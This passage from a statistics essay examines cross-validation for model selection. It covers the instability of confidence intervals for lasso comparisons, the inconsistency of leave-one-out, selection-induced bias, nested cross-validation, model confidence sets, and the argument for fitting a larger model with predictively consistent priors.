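The instability comes from features whose true coefficient is zero. The estimate of such a coefficient varies by about $1/\sqrt n$, which is also the size of the threshold. Replacing one data point moves the estimate by about $1/n$, so it pushes the estimate across the threshold with probability about $1/\sqrt n$. When that happens, the gap between the two fits changes by up to $1/n$, which is as large as the gap itself. Multiplying the probability by the square of this change, $1/n^2$, gives the $1/n^{2.5}$ in the table. A clearly non-zero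 coefficient does not cause this instability, because both fits shrink it and the gap between them stays at $1/n$. One zero coefficient is enough to make the comparison unstable, but if there are none, the instability disappears for soft-thresholding.

In simulations with ten features, four of which mattered, they ran tenfold cross-validation on samples of 100 to 100,000 points. The distribution of the estimated difference was close to normal, but wider than the error bars implied. Intervals for a single lasso fit contained the true value about as often as they should, but intervals for the difference contained it far too rarely, even as the sample size grew. The result was the same when the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, as most analysts do.

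A valid alternative is to compute a 97.5% interval for each model and subtract one from the other, using the end points that give the widest interval. In large samples, the result covers the difference at least 95% of the time. But this method doesn't account for the cancellation of shared noise, and in the simulations its interval was several orders of magnitude wider than the usual one.

The failure matters little when choosing a predictor, because the worse model predicts almost as well as the better one. With 90,000 training points, the two penalties are 300 and 301, and no soft-thresholding coefficient differs by more than 1/90,000 between the fits. But a researcher who publishes the interval as evidence that a small change improved a method could be badly wrong.

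### Finding the smaller true model

Now let $\mu=0$, so that always predicting 0 is both the true model and the better predictor. Leave-one-out prefers the sample mean whenever

$$\frac{N\bar Y_N^2}{s^2}>\frac{2N-1}{N-1}$$

In large samples, the right side is close to 2, which is AIC's threshold when $\sigma$ is known. Leave-one-out therefore makes the same mistake as AIC equally often, in the 16% of samples where the standardised mean $\sqrt N\,\bar Y_N/s$ is further from zero than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The mistake is more common with fewer folds, occurring in 18% of samples with ten, 21% with five and 33% with two, whatever the sample size.

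More data doesn't help choose between the models, although it makes each model's estimated error more accurate. The true difference in expected error is $1/N$ (with $\sigma=1$) and the noise in the estimated difference is about $\sqrt2/N$, so both shrink at the same rate. Wager's result doesn't apply because the sample mean approaches the truth too fast, with $\gamma=1/2$.

Shao showed in 1993 that the same problem affects leave-one-out in linear regression, and Yang extended such results to other regression methods in 2007. The remedy is to train on a small part of the data and keep nearly all of it for testing. In our example, with one split into $n$ training and $m$ test outcomes, the test score favours the sample mean if $\bar Y_{\text{train}}^2<2\,\bar Y_{\text{train}}\bar Y_{\text{test}}$. For normal data, the probability of this is exactly $\arctan(2\sqrt{n/m})/\pi$:

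| Share of data for training | Share for testing | Chance of wrongly choosing the sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 19% |
| 1% | 99% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2% |

The chance of error goes to zero only if $m/n$ grows without limit. Lei proves a strengthened version of Yang's theorem that covers any two regression models with bounded errors. Let $\Psi_n$ be the worse model's excess error after training on $n$ points, and suppose it exceeds the better model's by at least a fixed proportion. A test on $m$ points measures the difference with a standard error of about $\sqrt{\Psi_n/m}$. This standard error must be small compared with $\Psi_n$, so $m\Psi_n$ must grow without limit.

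If $\Psi_n$ is about $1/n$, as for a correct model with a fixed number of coefficients, the test set must become ever larger relative to the training set. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation always trains on at least half of the data, so it can't meet this requirement. If $\Psi_n$ shrinks more slowly, say as $n^{-2/3}$, $m$ only has to grow faster than $n^{2/3}$, and a fixed number of folds is enough.

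Training on a small part of the data makes sense only if the aim is to find the true model. With $\mu=0.1$ and 1,000 outcomes, $R_{1000}$ is what matters for prediction, and by that measure the sample mean is better than always predicting 0 by 0.009. An analyst who trains on 1% of the data compares the models by $R_{10}$ instead, and always predicting 0 is then better by 0.09.

The 16% of false selections also add little prediction error. When $\mu=0$, always using the sample mean adds $1/N$ to the error on average, and letting AIC choose adds $0.57/N$. The 16% of samples with false selections account for 57% of the error added by always using the sample mean because they are the samples where the sample mean is furthest from zero.

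Lei also describes a procedure for data that arrive one at a time, which scores each model on every new point before the model learns from it. Although it resembles leave-one-out, it does find the better model under suitable stability conditions. We can see why in our example, where the total loss of the sample mean when $\mu=0$ exceeds that of always predicting 0 by roughly $\log N-N\bar Y_N^2$, so the procedure applies nearly the same threshold as BIC. Yang's earlier theorem on consistent criteria implies that the procedure also shares BIC's weakness, which is that its worst-case prediction error is too high by a growing factor.

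### The winner's score

The selected model's estimated accuracy is usually too high. Suppose ten models all have an expected error of 1.00, and their estimates are independent, normal and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The lowest estimate is then 0.78 on average, which is 1.54 standard deviations below the true error. *Efficient estimation of selection-induced bias in Bayesian model selection* (McLatchie, 2023) defines *selection-induced bias* as the gap between the selected model's estimated and true accuracy.

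Estimates from the same data share much of their noise, and the shared part doesn't affect which model wins. With a correlation of 0.9 between any two estimates, the part specific to each model has a standard deviation of only 0.044:

| Number of models | Average lowest estimate, independent | Average lowest estimate, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

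Here the bias doesn't harm the choice, because all the models are equally good, but it misleads anyone who believes the winning score. If one model is much better than the rest, it wins nearly every time and there is little bias. The danger is greatest in procedures that make many such choices in a row, such as *forward search*, which adds features to a regression one at a time, always taking the one that most improves the estimate. With 50 candidate features, the first ten steps compare 455 models, and each step builds on features that were chosen partly by luck.

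McLatchie proposes a correction that uses *order statistics*, the values of a sample sorted by size. Their theory gives the expected lead that the top-scoring of several equally good models would have by chance. In the second row of the table, where the estimates are correlated, this lead is 0.07, and adding it to the winner's 0.93 brings it back to 1.00. The method models the estimated differences between candidates and needs only the ordinary cross-validation results. Because it relies on theoretical assumptions, McLatchie also supplies a diagnostic for detecting when they may fail.

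The safer alternative is to cross-validate the selection itself, as Stone suggested in 1974. The analyst sets one fold aside, uses cross-validation on the rest to choose a model, fits the chosen model and scores it on the fold set aside, then repeats this for each fold. This works because a model includes its whole fitting procedure, so selecting by cross-validation and then fitting counts as a model with its own expected error. With 20 candidates and ten folds, the procedure takes 1,810 fits, compared with 200 for ordinary cross-validation. It is called nested cross-validation, a name also used for the method of Bates and colleagues for error bars.

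### Models that the data can't separate

Reporting only the selected model also hides how close the other candidates came. A *model confidence set* is a list of candidates that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Lei constructs two versions from cross-validation, where "best" means having the lowest average error across the predictors fitted in the folds.

One version computes an interval for each model's error, wide enough for all the intervals to hold at once, and drops a model only if its whole interval lies above that of some competitor. The other drops a model if some competitor beats it by more than the noise in the difference between their errors can explain, with an allowance for the number of comparisons. For our two models with $\mu=0.3$, the first version typically needs more than 4,000 outcomes to drop "always predict 0", while the second needs about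 160.

Lei proves that choosing the simplest model in the set with separate intervals finds the true model in linear regression, under fairly strong conditions, if the allowed error probability slowly goes to zero, which ordinary cross-validation fails to do. With differences, the same rule is much more cautious than ordinary leave-one-out. At the 95% level, it chooses the sample mean only if the standardised mean is further from zero than about 3.8. When $\mu=0$, that happens in about one sample in 7,000, compared with 16% for ordinary leave-one-out. But when $\mu=0.3$, the rule needs about 160 outcomes to be more likely than not to choose the sample mean, while ordinary leave-one-out needs 22.

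(The central limit theorem doesn't justify the margin for differences when $\mu=0$, because the comparison is then unstable in the sense of Bayle and colleagues. In this example the margin errs on the safe side.)

In *Model Class Selection*, Cecil and Mentch (2025) apply the idea to whole families of prediction rules. A lender might want to know whether any linear rule predicts loan defaults as well as the best random forest does. If so, the lender may prefer the linear rule because people can understand it. Cecil and Mentch fit a rule from each family on part of the data and compare the rules' losses on the rest. They drop a family if its rule does worse by more than the noise and a margin the user can set.

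They ask which families contain a rule as good as the best one available. This target differs from $R_n$ and is the one that matters with unlimited training data. If $\mu=0.1$, a large enough data set will exclude the family whose only member is "always predict 0". This happens even if the analyst wants a model for training sets of fewer than 100 outcomes, where that family predicts better than the sample mean.

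### Not selecting at all

When there is no clear winner, the blog post on leave-one-out recommends averaging the models' predictions rather than choosing one model. One method, *stacking*, uses the weights that give the combined prediction the best leave-one-out score. The post adds that if two models make almost the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one the analyst uses.

In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend using the largest model, with a carefully chosen prior. Their first example has 100 observations and compares a model that ignores a feature with one that estimates its coefficient $\beta$. They score predictions by their total log-probability and treat a difference of up to 4 as negligible. For $\beta$ above about 0.3, the larger model was better by more than 4. For very small $\beta$, the smaller model was slightly better,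 even though it was false. Methods that select or average models did worse than the larger model at intermediate values of $\beta$, where they still gave too much weight to the smaller one. Over the whole range, the larger model had the best expected performance.

A similar comparison is possible with the sample mean. Suppose a Bayesian's prior for $\mu$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. With 20 outcomes and $\sigma=1$, the best prediction is then 0.64 times the sample mean. The table gives the error in excess of the unavoidable 1:

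| $\mu$ | Always 0 | Sample mean | AIC chooses | 0.64 × sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.148 |

In the first four rows, shrinking the sample mean beats choosing between the two models by AIC. In the last row shrinking does much worse, because $\mu=1$ is more than three standard deviations from the prior mean. The advice not to select therefore depends on how good the prior is.

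Priors that look harmless can be poor in large models. Suppose we give every coefficient an independent normal prior with variance 1, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. The prior variance of the predictable part of the outcome then equals the number of features. If the noise also has variance 1, under this prior we would expect 5 features to explain about 83% of the variation in the outcome, and 30 features about 97%. Analysts seldom believe, before seeing data, that their features will explain so much.

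Riha and colleagues call a prior *predictively consistent* if this variance stays bounded and stabilizes as the model grows. One way to do this is to put a prior on the share of variation that the features explain together and divide that share among them, so that each feature gets a smaller portion when another is added.

They tested this on 100 observations with 30 correlated features that all mattered and together explained half of the variation. Accuracy fell as they added features with independent priors, but not with the shared prior, even with all 30 in the model. Logistic regression gave similar results. With uncorrelated features, the two priors sometimes performed equally well.

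The same reasoning applies to the polynomials that overfit the house prices. If we measure area in thousands of square feet, a 3,000-square-foot house has an area of 3, and the fifth power of 3 is 243. A prior that gives every coefficient the same variance therefore lets the fifth-degree term shift the prediction for that house 81 times as far as the linear term. Riha and colleagues conclude that when selecting a smaller model improves predictions, the analyst should suspect the larger model's prior.

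They still see a use for small models, because collecting fewer features saves money and a short formula is easier to explain. For those purposes, they recommend building the large model first and then looking for a smaller one that reproduces its predictions.

Riha and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from simulations with additive models, in which the contributions of the features add up. Someone choosing between a forest and a neural network may have no single larger model that contains both. Even within a single large model, the analyst has to choose a prior, and changing the prior gives a different model in the sense used here. Riha and colleagues support their choice by averaging accuracy on new data over hundreds of simulated training sets, so even their case against model selection uses estimates of expected predictive accuracy.
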